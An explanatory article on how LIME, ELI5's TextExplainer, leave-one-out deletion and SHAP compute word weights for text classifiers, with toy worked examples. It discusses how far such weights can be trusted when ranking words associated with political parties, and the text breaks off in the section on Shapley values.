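# Perturbation-based word weights for text classifiers, and how far to trust them when ranking political words

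## What is a word weight for a text classifier?

A text classifier is a model that reads a text and assigns a probability to each label in a fixed set. The labels can be "spam" and "not spam" or, in political research, the parties a speaker might belong to. A word weight is a number that measures, by some scoring method, how much one word pushes the prediction towards or away from a label. Researchers sort words by weight and often present the top of the ranking as a list of "left" and "right" words.

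Building a classifier starts with texts that are already correctly labelled. Parliamentary speeches are easy to label because the record of a debate lists each speaker and their party. For news, someone has to assign the labels. *The explanation makes sense* (2026) uses articles labelled left, centre or right, while Ghosh (2025), in *Explaining News Bias Detection*, uses single news sentences that experts marked as biased or not. A learning algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers until its probabilities fit the labels of the training texts, and the researchers test the model on texts they held back.

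A classifier's test score depends partly on which texts are held out of training. In *Analysing Austrian Parliamentary Speeches by Predicting Party Affiliations*, Sulollari, Karan and Roth (2026) used 88,219 speeches from 1996 to 2018 and put all of each member's speeches in either the training set or the test set. Had a member appeared in both, the classifier could have scored well by recognising that member's favourite phrases, without learning anything about the party. The classifier was mediocre on single speeches, but when the researchers averaged its probabilities over all of a member's speeches, it named the right party for 88.6% of members, excluding the tenth who spoke least. A single speech therefore often carries only weak evidence of party, which matters when a method explains the prediction for one speech.

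### From text to numbers

A classifier does arithmetic, so the text has to become numbers first. The simplest way is to count words. Each speech becomes a row in a table, each word in the vocabulary becomes a column, and each cell holds the number of times the word occurs in the speech. This discards word order, so "the left attacks the right" and "the right attacks the left" produce the same row.

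Researchers usually clean the text before counting words. In *Read My Lips*, Sapiro-Gheiler (2018) classified US senators by party from their speeches between 1995 and 2014. He removed punctuation, reduced words to stems so that "vote", "votes" and "voted" count as one, and removed stop words, very common words such as "the" or "also" that carry little topical meaning. Even then, frequency alone does little to distinguish the parties. In the first of the ten sessions he studied, "senat" and "presid" were the two most frequent stems for both Democrats and Republicans, and the parties shared nine of their top ten stems.

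TF-IDF, short for term frequency times inverse document frequency, is the usual correction. It scales down words that turn up everywhere. The documentation of scikit-learn's *TfidfTransformer*, part of a widely used Python library, gives this default formula, with "ln" for the natural logarithm:

tf-idf(t, d) = tf(t, d) × [ln((1 + n) / (1 + df(t))) + 1]

Here tf(t, d) is the number of times word t occurs in document d, n is the number of documents, and df(t) is the number of documents that contain t. In a set of 1,000 speeches, a word that occurs in every speech has a multiplier of 1. A word that occurs in only nine has a multiplier of ln(1001/10) + 1, or about 5.6, so a single use of it counts more than five times as much. By default the library then rescales each row to the same length, so a word's value also depends on what else is in the speech. One common textbook version of the formula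 leaves out the final "+ 1", which reduces the value of a word found in every document to almost zero. Two researchers who both report using TF-IDF may therefore have given their classifiers rather different numbers.

Transformers, the neural networks behind current language models, take in tokens instead of counts. A token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. A model may split a long Swedish compound such as "arbetsmarknadspolitik" (labour market policy) into several tokens, whose scores must then be combined to get a weight for the whole word. Ghosh adds them up. Unlike a table of counts, a transformer keeps the order of the tokens and represents each one by numbers that depend on the text around it, so "right" gets different numbers in "the right to strike" and "the far right".

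BERT is the transformer that appears most often in this kind of research. It first learns general patterns of language by guessing masked words (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026, *Speech and Language Processing*). Researchers then fine-tune it by continuing the training on their own labelled speeches. BERT can read only a limited number of tokens at once, so some researchers cut off the end of a long speech, and the words they cut cannot affect the prediction. Sulollari and colleagues instead split long speeches into chunks of 256 tokens and averaged the results.

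### Readable coefficients and black boxes

For some classifiers, finding the word weights takes no special method. Logistic regression, which Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, use to introduce text classification, learns one coefficient for each word. With two labels, the probability of the first is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Each x is the count or TF-IDF value of a word, each w is that word's coefficient, and b is a constant. Words with positive coefficients are evidence for the first label, and words with negative coefficients are evidence for the second.

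In an invented example, the first label is a conservative party and "taxes" has a coefficient of 1.2 on raw counts, so each additional use of the word adds 1.2 to z. One more use raises the probability of the conservative label from 50% to 77% in one speech, but from 95% to just over 98% in another. The same coefficient can therefore change the probability by different amounts, which is one reason why a method that scores words by changes in probability need not reproduce the coefficients.

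Reading coefficients still takes some care. Jurafsky and Martin point out that features need comparable ranges before their values can be compared, and that a feature that happens to occur with only one label in the training data gets a very high weight. A rare place name that only one party's members mentioned could top the list for that reason. Developers usually add a penalty on large coefficients to limit this effect.

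Saynova, Bruinsma and colleagues (2023), in *Class Explanations*, did this for the Swedish parliament, using speeches by Social Democrats and Moderates (the main centre-right party) from 1993 to 2018. They first blanked out most references to parties and politicians, because criticism of an opponent in a debate can reveal the speaker's party. Logistic regression on single words then reached 76.9% accuracy, while two human annotators reached 58% and 56% on a sample of 100 speeches. The words with informative coefficients included "sjuka" (sick), "arbetslösa" (unemployed) and "arbetslinjen" (the employment line, a Moderate catchphrase). They also included "också" (also), so the classifier relied partly on stop words that few people would think to check.

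The same researchers fine-tuned a Swedish BERT model on these speeches and got 78.4%. Such a model has roughly a hundred million parameters, and none of them is a coefficient for the word "unemployed". *Does Faithfulness Conflict with Plausibility?* (2024) attributes the difficulty of interpreting such models to the many layers of non-linear transformation between input and output. Saynova (2023), in *Text Representations and Explainability for Political Science Applications*, notes that a trained network is deterministic when it makes a prediction, so one could in principle follow every calculation. In practice there are far too many for a person to follow, so researchers treat the network as a black box, a model they examine only through its inputs and outputs.

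An extra point and a half of accuracy doesn't seem worth giving up coefficients that anyone can read. The Austrian comparison from 2026 is more favourable to BERT, but the size of its lead depends on the party. Sulollari and colleagues report F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and combine how many of a party's members the classifier finds with how often it is right when it names that party. For the Social Democrats, BERT scored 0.89 against 0.78 for logistic regression on TF-IDF values. For the right-wing Freedom Party, it scored 0.88 against 0.87. The word-based model also misattributed a Social Democrat's speeches that mentioned "immigration" to right-wing parties, even when the speech was in favour of immigration.

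A third route is to ask a large language model for the party directly. *C-QUERI* (2025), a study of hearings in the US Congress, tries all three and counts readable feature scores as an advantage of the older machine-learning methods. Sulollari and colleagues also considered prompting, but stayed with BERT because it did well enough with a fraction of the computing power. So black boxes are common in this field, and people who use them still want word weights. They usually get them by perturbation, which means making altered copies of a text, mostly by deleting or masking words, and recording how the classifier's probabilities change. LIME, the best-known method of this kind, fits a simple linear model to the results and uses its coefficients as word weights.

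### Terms for judging an explanation

A local explanation accounts for one prediction, such as why the classifier assigned a particular speech on sick pay to the Social Democrats. A global explanation describes how the classifier behaves over many texts, including which words generally move it towards that party. In logistic regression both come from the same coefficients, since a word's contribution to z in one speech is its coefficient times its value there. A transformer has no such coefficients, and Saynova and colleagues found that "budgetpropositionen" (the budget bill) pushed towards the Moderates in some speeches and towards the Social Democrats in others, most likely because the two parties mention it in different contexts.

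Stability is how far a ranking stays the same when something that should not matter changes. If a researcher runs LIME twice on the same speech with the same classifier, and "welfare" drops from first place to sixth, the drop comes from the method. *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (2026) refers to LIME's documented instability across repeated runs. But if the researcher retrains the classifier between runs, a different ranking may not be a sign of instability, because it may correctly describe a different classifier.

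The remaining two terms, faithfulness and plausibility, are easy to confuse. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and plausibility as how convincing it is to people. In Saynova's example, a person might call a speech right-leaning because the speaker asks for lower taxes, while a model attaches importance to "the" and "and", whose frequencies differ slightly between the parties. For that model, a list with "taxes" at the top would be plausible but unfaithful, while a list with "the" at the top would be faithful but implausible to most readers.

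Expert approval is therefore the wrong test of faithfulness. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) notes that researchers often measure plausibility by comparing the words a model highlights with those people highlight. A political scientist who approves a list of party words is informally doing much the same thing. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by looking at an explanation, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would get better at telling good predictions from bad ones, although the highlights are unrelated to how the model made those predictions.

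Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that faithfulness should be treated as a matter of degree, since every explanation simplifies and it is always possible to find a case where it fails. There is still no agreed way to measure how faithful an explanation is. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls faithfulness an open validation problem because the available tests rest on different assumptions and their results can vary across tasks and models.

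### Three claims behind one list

One of the Swedish lists that Saynova and colleagues drew from their BERT classifier ranks "skattesänkningarna" (the tax cuts) fourth among the words for the Social Democrats. A reader might draw several conclusions from this, each of which needs its own evidence: that the word affected the prediction for a particular speech, that the classifier generally treats it as a sign of a Social Democrat, that Social Democrats talk about tax cuts more than Moderates do, or, more hastily, that Social Democrats like tax cuts.

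Testing the claim about one prediction takes only a single speech and access to the classifier. If removing the word lowers the probability, and the word keeps its rank when the scoring is run again, the results would support the claim for that speech only.

Testing the claim about the classifier in general requires many speeches from outside the training set, including some that the classifier gets wrong. Even then, the claim applies only to that classifier. Ghosh compared two models fine-tuned to detect bias in news sentences, with accuracies of 85% and 82% on the same test set. The highest-scoring words included "boasted" and "bloated" for one model and "heartlessness" and "flippantly" for the other. A few words, such as "dubious", were on both lists. A reader who saw only one list could easily mistake it for a description of biased news.

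The claim about how politicians speak is the most interesting to most readers and the hardest to support. Jurafsky and Martin treat testing such hypotheses as a separate use of logistic regression, which requires controlling for confounds, other factors that could produce the same association. In a parliament, these would include the topic of the debate, the year and a few very talkative members. In the Austrian word-based model, "immigration" pushed the classification of speeches towards the right-wing parties, but this did not show what the Social Democrat was saying about immigration. Saynova and colleagues accept that a list of sensible-looking words is only a first check, and they also read the twenty words on either side of a term to see whether the party's own policies appear there.

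Being in the majority is another confound, and older Senate data suggest that it can greatly reduce a classifier's accuracy. Sapiro-Gheiler trained a decision tree classifier on the 1997–98 session, when Republicans held the Senate. It identified the party of 85% of senators correctly in that session, but only 24% in the 2007–08 session, when Democrats held the Senate. That is well below chance. Every tree he trained on a session with a Republican majority scored below 40% on the 2007–08 session. His other types of classifier fell below 50% far less often, so part of the drop may be specific to decision trees. But he also suggests that words such as "budget" and "pass" may go with the majority party and "veto" with the minority. If so, a list of "Republican words" from 1997 was partly a list of words that senators use when their party holds the majority. *C-QUERI* treats party and majority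 status as two separate labels to predict, so researchers can check for this confound.

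## How does LIME compute the weight of a word?

In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). They reasoned that a simple formula may be unable to summarize a complicated classifier for every text, but may do well enough for texts that closely resemble one speech.

LIME's word weights are the coefficients of a surrogate model, a linear formula that imitates the classifier. LIME fits this formula to the classifier's probabilities and never uses the speaker's real party. If the classifier wrongly classifies a Social Democrat as a Moderate, the weights therefore explain that wrong prediction.

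### From a speech to a list of weights

Mardaoui and Garreau (2021), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, set out how the method handles text. With the default settings it goes as follows:

1. List the d distinct words of the text.
2. Draw a number s from 1 to d, with every number equally likely.
3. Choose s of the distinct words at random and delete every occurrence of them.
4. Give the shortened copy to the classifier and record the probability of the label to explain.
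5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 to build up a set of 5,000 texts, which also includes the original.
6. Give each copy a closeness score, which is higher the fewer words the copy has lost.
7. Fit a linear regression in which copies with high scores count for more, and report the words with the largest coefficients, positive or negative.

LIME keeps or removes all occurrences of a word together. If a speech uses "taxes" ten times, each copy contains either all ten or none, and the word gets a single weight. The LIME library's documentation describes another mode for classifiers that use word order, such as BERT. In that mode, LIME treats each position in the text separately and replaces the words it removes with the placeholder "UNKWORDZ", so "taxes" can have a high weight in the first sentence and a low one in the last.

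LIME can only give weights to words that appear in the text. Suppose a classifier were more likely to label a speaker Moderate when their speech didn't mention unemployment. LIME could not give "unemployment" a weight for such a speech, because the word would not be there to delete.

Since every value of s is equally likely, a copy loses on average (d + 1)/2 of the text's d distinct words, just over half. The number lost varies widely. In a speech with 100 distinct words, about a tenth of the copies lose ten words or fewer, and another tenth lose more than 90. Interpreto, a library with its own version of LIME, instead perturbs each word with a probability of 0.5 by default. The average loss is about the same, but nearly every copy of that speech would lose between 35 and 65 words.

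Each explanation takes thousands of queries to the classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues still explained a prediction by a random forest (a classifier that averages many decision trees) in under three seconds on a laptop. But explaining all the Austrian parliamentary speeches that Sulollari and colleagues used would take about 441 million queries.

### The closeness score and the regression

To compare a copy with the original, LIME writes each as a row of d numbers, with a 1 for every distinct word that is present and a 0 for every word that is missing. The original is a row of ones. LIME then takes the cosine distance between the two rows, which is one minus the cosine of the angle between them. For a copy that has lost s words, the cosine is (d − s) / (√d × √(d − s)), which simplifies to √(1 − s/d). The closeness score of the copy is

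π = exp(−(1 − √(1 − s/d))² / (2ν²))

The bandwidth ν (the Greek letter nu) controls how quickly the score falls as words are removed. Its default is 0.25, which the library's documentation lists as 25 because the code multiplies the distances by 100. At that setting, a copy scores about 0.98 when 10% of its distinct words are removed, 0.50 when half are, and 0.02 when 90% are.

The score depends only on the share of distinct words that are missing. For the text "cut taxes for families", a copy without "for" gets the same score as a copy without "taxes", although most readers would say the second differs much more from the original.

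The default setting is also less local than the method's name suggests. In a long text, copies missing more than a tenth of their distinct words account for about 80% of the total score. LIME's word weights therefore mostly reflect how the classifier treats texts with many words missing, and reflect less how it treats texts that differ from the speech by a word or two. Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose ν.

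The regression comes next. Let yᵢ be the classifier's probability for copy i, and let zᵢⱼ be 1 if the copy still contains word j and 0 if it does not. LIME chooses the intercept β₀ and the word weights β₁ to β_d that make this sum as small as possible:

Σᵢ πᵢ (yᵢ − β₀ − β₁zᵢ₁ − … − β_d zᵢ_d)² + λ Σⱼ βⱼ²

The first part adds up the surrogate's squared errors, each multiplied by its copy's closeness score. The second part is a penalty on large coefficients, which makes this a ridge regression. The penalty's strength, λ, is 1 by default. For a text of a few dozen distinct words, the penalty hardly matters because the first part adds up errors over 5,000 copies. Mardaoui and Garreau ignore the penalty in their analysis.

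LIME also limits the number of words it uses, because a list of several hundred weights would be hard to read. Ribeiro and colleagues seek a surrogate that balances low error near the text against low complexity. For text, they treat any surrogate with more than K words as infinitely complex, which rules it out. They select the K words with Lasso, a regression whose penalty sets many coefficients to exactly zero, and then fit the weights for those words only.

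The current library chooses words slightly differently. According to the LIME documentation, it reports ten words by default. If the user requests six or fewer, LIME adds words to the surrogate one at a time. For more than six, it first fits a regression on all the words and keeps those with the largest coefficients. It then fits the final surrogate using only the selected words. A word's published weight can therefore depend slightly on how many words the researcher requested.

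The library also returns the surrogate's prediction for the original text and the surrogate's R², the share of the variation in the classifier's probabilities that the surrogate reproduces. Both help a reader judge a list of words, but the list itself doesn't include them.

### A worked example

An invented classifier shows what the regression does. For the text "cut taxes for families", let the probability of a conservative party be

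p = 0.30 + 0.40·[cut and taxes both present] − 0.10·[families present]

where a bracket equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. The full text gets 0.30 + 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.60.

Four words have 16 possible subsets, including the full text and the empty text. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose LIME used each subset once, gave them all the same closeness score and dropped the ridge penalty. A word's weight would then be the average probability over the eight subsets that contain it, minus the average over the eight that do not. Of the eight subsets with "cut", half also have "taxes" and half have "families", so the average is 0.30 + 0.20 − 0.05 = 0.45. Without "cut" the average is 0.30 − 0.05 = 0.25, so the weight of "cut" is 0.20.

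The same calculation gives 0.20 for "taxes", 0 for "for" and −0.10 for "families", with an intercept of 0.20. The surrogate therefore predicts 0.20 + 0.20 + 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.50 for the full text, while the classifier gives 0.60. The table compares the two models' outputs on some other copies.

| Words left in the copy | Classifier | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| cut, taxes, for, families | 0.60 | 0.50 |
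| cut, taxes, for | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| taxes, for, families | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| for, families | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| none | 0.30 | 0.20 |

The surrogate is off by 0.10 on each of the 16 subsets. It is too low when "cut" and "taxes" are both present or both absent, and too high when only one is present. These errors arise because the classifier adds 0.40 for the combination of the two words, while the surrogate can only add a fixed amount for each word. The best fit gives each word half of the 0.40 and lowers the intercept. More sampling would not reduce the error, since the calculation already uses every possible subset. The R² is 0.69, so the surrogate misses almost a third of the variation even in this simple classifier.

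The LIME project's introductory page tells users to subtract the weights of removed words from the predicted probability to see what the classifier would predict without them. In the example, by this rule, removing "cut" should lower the probability from 0.60 to 0.40, but it actually falls to 0.20. The rule fails here because the weight of "cut", 0.20, is an average over copies in which "taxes" is present half the time, while "taxes" is always present in the speech itself. For removing both words, the rule correctly gives 0.20.

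LIME's actual sampling and closeness scores change the numbers somewhat. Applying Mardaoui and Garreau's formulas to this text with the default bandwidth gives weights of about 0.26 each for "cut" and "taxes", −0.13 for "families" and −0.03 for "for". The surrogate's prediction for the full text rises only to 0.51. The weights of "cut" and "taxes" rise because copies with few deletions now count for more, and those copies usually still contain the other word of the pair.

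LIME gives "for" a weight of −0.03 even though the classifier ignores that word. This happens because LIME first decides how many words to delete from each copy, so words tend to survive together, and a copy that still contains "for" has probably lost few of the others. In the regression, "for" therefore acts as a sign of how many words are left, which slightly improves a fit that cannot be exact. Mardaoui and Garreau note that LIME for tabular data provably gives a weight of zero to anything the model does not use, but that they could not prove the same for text. The toy classifier is a small counterexample. For rules of this kind, these stray weights shrink towards zero in long texts, at least with a large bandwidth. Still, a small weight near the bottom of a list does not prove that the classifier uses the word.

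### What LIME gives for simple classifiers

Mardaoui and Garreau asked whether LIME gives sensible results for classifiers that are already easy to understand. If it failed on those, there would be little reason to trust it on BERT. They proved that, with enough copies, the word weights settle close to fixed values, and derived a formula for them. Their analysis covers the default version of the software as of October 2020, except that it omits the limit on the number of words.

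When the bandwidth is very large and the text has many distinct words, a word's weight is about three times the difference between the classifier's average probability over copies that keep the word and the same average for a typical word in the text. A word therefore gets a high weight if the copies that keep it have unusually high probabilities on average.

#### Explanations add up

The fixed values are linear in the model, so if a classifier's output is the sum of two simpler functions, each word's weight is the sum of its weights for those two functions. A random forest averages many decision trees, so its LIME weights are the averages of the individual trees' weights. The toy classifier can also be split into a constant, a rule about "cut" and "taxes", and a rule about "families". The constant adds nothing to any word's weight, and the "families" rule affects only the weight of "families".

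Because LIME fits a linear model and the probabilities of two parties sum to 1, a word's weight for one party is the negative of its weight for the other. If each word already has a sign, separate "left" and "right" lists from the same two-party speech add no information. With more parties, LIME explains each label separately, and a word with a negative weight for the Freedom Party may have a positive weight for any of the others.

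#### Rules about the presence of words

The second group of results concerns rules such as "the text contains all of these words". For a rule about a single word, LIME gives that word a weight of 1 and every other word 0, which is correct. For a rule that requires p words, Mardaoui and Garreau showed that LIME gives those words large positive weights and the rest small ones. Their approximations for a large bandwidth and a long text imply a weight of about 6 / ((p + 1)(p + 2)) for each word in the rule.

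That comes to 0.5 each for two words, 0.3 each for three and 0.14 each for five. So if a classifier recognised a party by a five-word slogan, each word would get a weight of 0.14, although deleting any one of them would remove the whole effect. A single word with a much weaker influence on the prediction could rank above all five.

Decision trees combine several such rules. One tree that Mardaoui and Garreau tested returns 1 if a restaurant review contains "food", or if it contains both "about" and "everything", and 0 otherwise. The same approximations give a weight of about 0.7 for "food" and 0.2 for each of the other two words. In 100 runs with default settings on a review of 35 distinct words, LIME's weights agreed well with the exact theory, and "food" had the largest weight.

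I would not call the 0.2 for "about" wrong, but it is easy to misread.

Deleting "about" from the full review leaves the prediction at 1, because the review still contains "food". "About" affects the prediction only in copies without "food". In the toy text, LIME gave "cut" a weight equal to half its effect in the full text. Here, it gives "about" some weight even though deleting the word from the full text changes nothing.

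#### Linear models on TF-IDF values

The third result concerns a model that multiplies each word's TF-IDF value by a coefficient and adds up the products. Here one might expect LIME to return each coefficient times the word's TF-IDF value. Mardaoui and Garreau found that it does, except for a constant factor:

word weight ≈ 1.36 × coefficient × TF-IDF value

The factor comes from rescaling every text to the same length. When LIME deletes some words, rescaling raises the values of those that remain. Copies that keep a given word have lost about a third of the others on average, rather than half, because copies with fewer deletions are more likely to keep any particular word. This raises the word's value by a factor of about 1/√(2/3), or 1.22. Copies that keep both the given word and a second one have lost about a quarter of the rest, which gives 1/√(3/4), or 1.15. The regression combines the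 two as 3 × 1.22 − 2 × 1.15, which is 1.36.

The derivation assumes that the bandwidth is so large that all copies count equally, that the text has many distinct words, that no single word dominates its TF-IDF values, and that LIME reports every word. The default bandwidth of 0.25 is much smaller than the first assumption requires, but the formula still closely matched 100 runs on a review with 29 distinct words. At a bandwidth of 0.05, it overestimated the size of the weights.

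The result also requires a linear score, such as the z of a logistic regression, whereas LIME normally explains the probability. While z stays close to 0, the probability changes by about a quarter as much as z, so the weights are also about a quarter as large and keep their order. When the classifier is almost certain about a speech, the probability responds much less to changes in z near the full text than near the heavily cut copies, and the simple formula no longer applies.

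Even where the formula holds, LIME may rank the words in a speech differently from the classifier's coefficients. Suppose "taxes" has a coefficient of 2 and a TF-IDF value of 0.10 in some speech, while "families" has a coefficient of 1 and a value of 0.30. Their LIME weights would be about 0.27 and 0.41. "Families" ranks first because the speaker repeats it often, although "taxes" is the stronger sign of the party per unit of TF-IDF. This is reasonable for a local explanation, but it means the top word for a speech is not necessarily the most partisan word in it.

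### How TextExplainer changes the recipe

Researchers who report using LIME have not all used the same software. Another implementation for text is *TextExplainer*, part of ELI5, a Python library for inspecting machine-learning models. It also makes 5,000 altered copies of the text by default and fits a simple model to the classifier's probabilities, but otherwise differs in almost every detail.

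ELI5 deletes words in two ways. According to its source code, about 70% of the copies lose individual occurrences of words, so one "taxes" can disappear while the other nine stay. The other 30% lose every occurrence of the chosen words, as in the original method. Both procedures delete anywhere from one word to the whole text.

TextExplainer measures closeness by cosine similarity alone, without the exponential formula. A copy that has lost 10% of its words scores 0.95, one that has lost half scores 0.71, and one that has lost 90% scores 0.32. The last score is more than ten times that in the original library, so copies missing most of their words affect the word weights much more. Users can set an optional parameter to make the score fall faster.

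TextExplainer's surrogate is a logistic regression, so its coefficients are in log-odds (z). The original library instead fits a regression to the probabilities. A weight of 0.20 from the original library means 20 percentage points of probability, while a coefficient of 0.20 from TextExplainer raises a probability of 50% to about 55%. Putting numbers from both tools in the same table would therefore be misleading.

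Standard software for logistic regression requires a definite label for each example, but the black box outputs probabilities. TextExplainer therefore repeats each copy ten times and draws the labels at random in proportion to the probabilities. A copy with a 0.7 probability of "conservative" becomes, on average, seven conservative examples and three others. The regression uses an elastic-net penalty, a mixture of the ridge and Lasso penalties, which shrinks coefficients and can set some to zero.

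TextExplainer also gives coefficients to pairs of neighbouring words. This would help with the toy classifier, because the pair "cut taxes" remains in a perturbed text only if both words do. A surrogate with a coefficient for that pair could reproduce the classifier almost exactly, and a reader might see that the combination matters. The penalty might still spread some of the credit over the two single words. And if the speaker had said "cut spending and taxes", the two words would not be neighbours, so the pair would not help.

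By default, TextExplainer holds back 30% of the copies and tests the surrogate on them. It reports how often the surrogate and the classifier give the same label, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much their probabilities differ and is 0 when they match exactly. Copies closer to the original text count more in both scores. In the ELI5 tutorial, the surrogate for a message about kidney stones matched the classifier's label on 98.6% of the held-out copies, with a divergence of 0.02.

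A low score can reveal a bad explanation. The tutorial includes an artificial classifier that assigns a message to medicine if it contains "medication" or has an odd number of characters. TextExplainer found "medication" but had no feature for the length of the text, and agreement fell to 79%. After the developers added a feature for odd and even length, agreement rose to 100%.

High scores are weaker evidence. The same tutorial explains a classifier that works on sequences of four or five characters. TextExplainer agreed with it on 92% of the held-out copies, again with a divergence of 0.02, and highlighted plausible whole words. But every copy had been made by deleting whole words, so the test could not show that the classifier was responding to parts of words. When the developers deleted single characters instead, agreement was 56% with 5,000 copies and 86% with 50,000. Explaining that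 one message took longer than training the classifier.

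## How do SHAP and permutation importance differ from LIME?

LIME, SHAP and permutation importance all score a word by removing it and measuring how the classifier's output changes. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) includes all three in a family of 26 such methods. But they remove the word from different texts and average the changes differently, so they can give the same word very different scores.

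Researchers use the word "permutation" for three unrelated things, which adds to the confusion. In the R version of LIME, "n_permutations" sets the number of perturbed copies, according to the package manual on CRAN, the main archive of R packages. LIME makes these copies by deleting words, not rearranging them. In the theory of Shapley values, a permutation is an order for adding the words of a text one by one. In permutation importance, it is a random shuffle of one column in the table of word counts, so that each speech receives some other speech's count for that word. Without further detail, "5,000 permutations" in a paper could refer to any of these.

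### Deleting one word at a time

The simplest method in the family is leave-one-out deletion. A researcher deletes one word from the text, keeps the rest, and records how far the probability falls. If v(S) is the classifier's probability when only the words in the set S remain, and N is the set of all the words in the text, then

leave-one-out score of word j = v(N) − v(N without j)

For a text with 300 distinct words this takes 301 queries, compared with 5,000 for LIME.

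The toy classifier from the LIME example starts at 0.30, adds 0.40 if "cut" and "taxes" are both present, and subtracts 0.10 if "families" is present. It gives "cut taxes for families" a probability of 0.60. Removing "cut" lowers the probability to 0.20, so "cut" scores 0.40, and so does "taxes". "Families" scores −0.10 and "for" scores 0. Each score correctly measures the effect of removing that word alone. But the four scores add up to 0.70, while the full text is only 0.30 above the empty text, because the 0.40 for the pair is counted once for each word.

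### Shapley values

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a payout among players who earned it together. For a text classifier, the players are the words and the payout is the probability. If you build the text from nothing by adding one word at a time, each word changes the probability by an amount that can depend on the order. A word's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders.

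In the toy text, "cut" adds 0.40 if "taxes" is already there and nothing otherwise. "Taxes" comes before "cut" in half of the 24 possible orders, so the Shapley value of "cut" is 0.20. By the same reasoning "taxes" gets 0.20, "families" −0.10 and "for" 0.

Listing every order is wasteful, because the change depends only on which words came earlier, not on how they were arranged. The usual formula therefore adds up over sets of words. For a text with d distinct words,

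φⱼ = Σ [|S|! × (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S with j) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over every set S that does not contain word j, and |S| is the number of words in S. The fraction with factorials is the share of all orders in which exactly the words in S come before j.

Olsen and Jullum (2024), in *Improving the Weighting Strategy in KernelSHAP*, list four axioms that together single out this formula:

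- **Efficiency:** the values add up to the difference between the full text and the empty one. In the toy text, 0.20 + 0.20 + 0 − 0.10 = 0.30, which is 0.60 minus 0.30.
- **Symmetry:** two words that always contribute equally get equal values.
- **Dummy:** a word that never changes the output gets zero.
- **Linearity:** if the output is a weighted sum of several functions, so are the values.

Leave-one-out deletion violates efficiency because its weights total 0.70. On the same text, LIME with its default settings also violates efficiency, because its surrogate predicted 0.51 where the classifier gave 0.60. It violates the dummy axiom too, because it gave "for" a weight of −0.03.

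In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) based their case for SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) on a result of this kind. They showed that any other method that explains a prediction as a sum of word scores must violate efficiency or consistency. Consistency means that if a classifier changes so that a word contributes at least as much as before in every context, the word's score must not fall.

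These rules are sensible for dividing a prediction among words, but some questions don't require scores that add up. For example, leave-one-out deletion directly shows what the classifier would do if a speaker dropped one phrase.

Shapley values also depend on how the software represents a word's absence. With raw text, it usually deletes or masks the word. With a table of word counts, SHAP instead fills in counts from other speeches and averages the predictions. Lundberg and Lee show that in a linear model with independent features, the SHAP value is then the coefficient times the difference between the word's count in this speech and its average count. Suppose "unemployment" has a coefficient of −1 for the Moderate label and appears 0.4 times per speech on average. A speech that never mentions it gets a SHAP value of +0.4 for "unemployment", in log-odds. Methods that delete words, including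 LIME, give absent words no weight. Two sets of SHAP values for the same speech may therefore include different words.

### How KernelSHAP weights the copies

With 30 distinct words there are more than a billion sets to go through, so exact Shapley values are out of reach for most speeches. KernelSHAP estimates them with a weighted linear regression on perturbed copies, just as LIME fits its surrogate. Lundberg and Lee proved that the regression returns exact Shapley values if it includes every possible copy, has no penalty on large coefficients, and gives a copy with m of the d words left this weight:

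k(m) = (d − 1) / [C(d, m) × m × (d − m)]

C(d, m) is the number of ways to choose m words out of d. The formula divides by zero for the full text and the empty text, so their weight is infinite. The surrogate therefore has to match the classifier exactly on both, which is how KernelSHAP guarantees efficiency.

The table compares this kernel with LIME's default closeness score for a text of four words. Only the relative sizes within a column matter.

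| Words left | LIME closeness score | Shapley kernel |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.00 | infinite |
| 3 | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.125 |
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0.0003 | infinite |

Unlike LIME's score, the Shapley kernel is symmetric. It gives a copy with one word left the same weight as a copy with one word missing, and it gives the least weight to copies with about half the words. In a text of 100 distinct words, copies with ten words or fewer hold about 29% of the total Shapley weight, excluding the empty and full texts. With LIME's default sampling and bandwidth, they hold about 0.2%.

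The Shapley kernel needs nearly empty copies because they show what a word does on its own. But a classifier's output on a one-word "speech" may not mean much. Ye and Durrett (2021) raised this doubt in *Can Explanations Be Useful for Calibrating Black Box Models?*, after using both methods to predict when a question-answering model would be wrong. On a set of deliberately misleading questions, predictions based on LIME weights were right 70.3% of the time and those based on SHAP 69.3%. That gap is smaller than the variation between their runs, so the doubt rests more on the reasoning than on the result.

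The choice of kernel can matter a great deal, though. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2016) explained the same decision trees with both kernels. For a tree that used three of 100 features, the effects changed noticeably in size. For a tree that used all ten of its features, some effects reversed direction. In a political word list, a reversal would move a word from the left column to the right.

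KernelSHAP still has to sample copies of the text. In the standard procedure, as Olsen and Jullum describe it, KernelSHAP draws the number of words to keep, favoring very small and very large numbers, then picks that many words at random. A copy's weight in the regression is the number of times it was drawn. Olsen and Jullum replaced these random counts with fixed weights and, on tabular data, needed 5% to 50% fewer distinct copies for the same accuracy.

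### When either word is enough

If the toy classifier added the 0.40 when at least one of "cut" and "taxes" was present, instead of requiring both, the full text would still get 0.60 and the empty text 0.30.

Leave-one-out deletion now gives both "cut" and "taxes" a score of 0, because either word alone adds the full 0.40 to the probability. A reader of these scores would conclude that the classifier ignores both words, although deleting both lowers the probability by 0.40.

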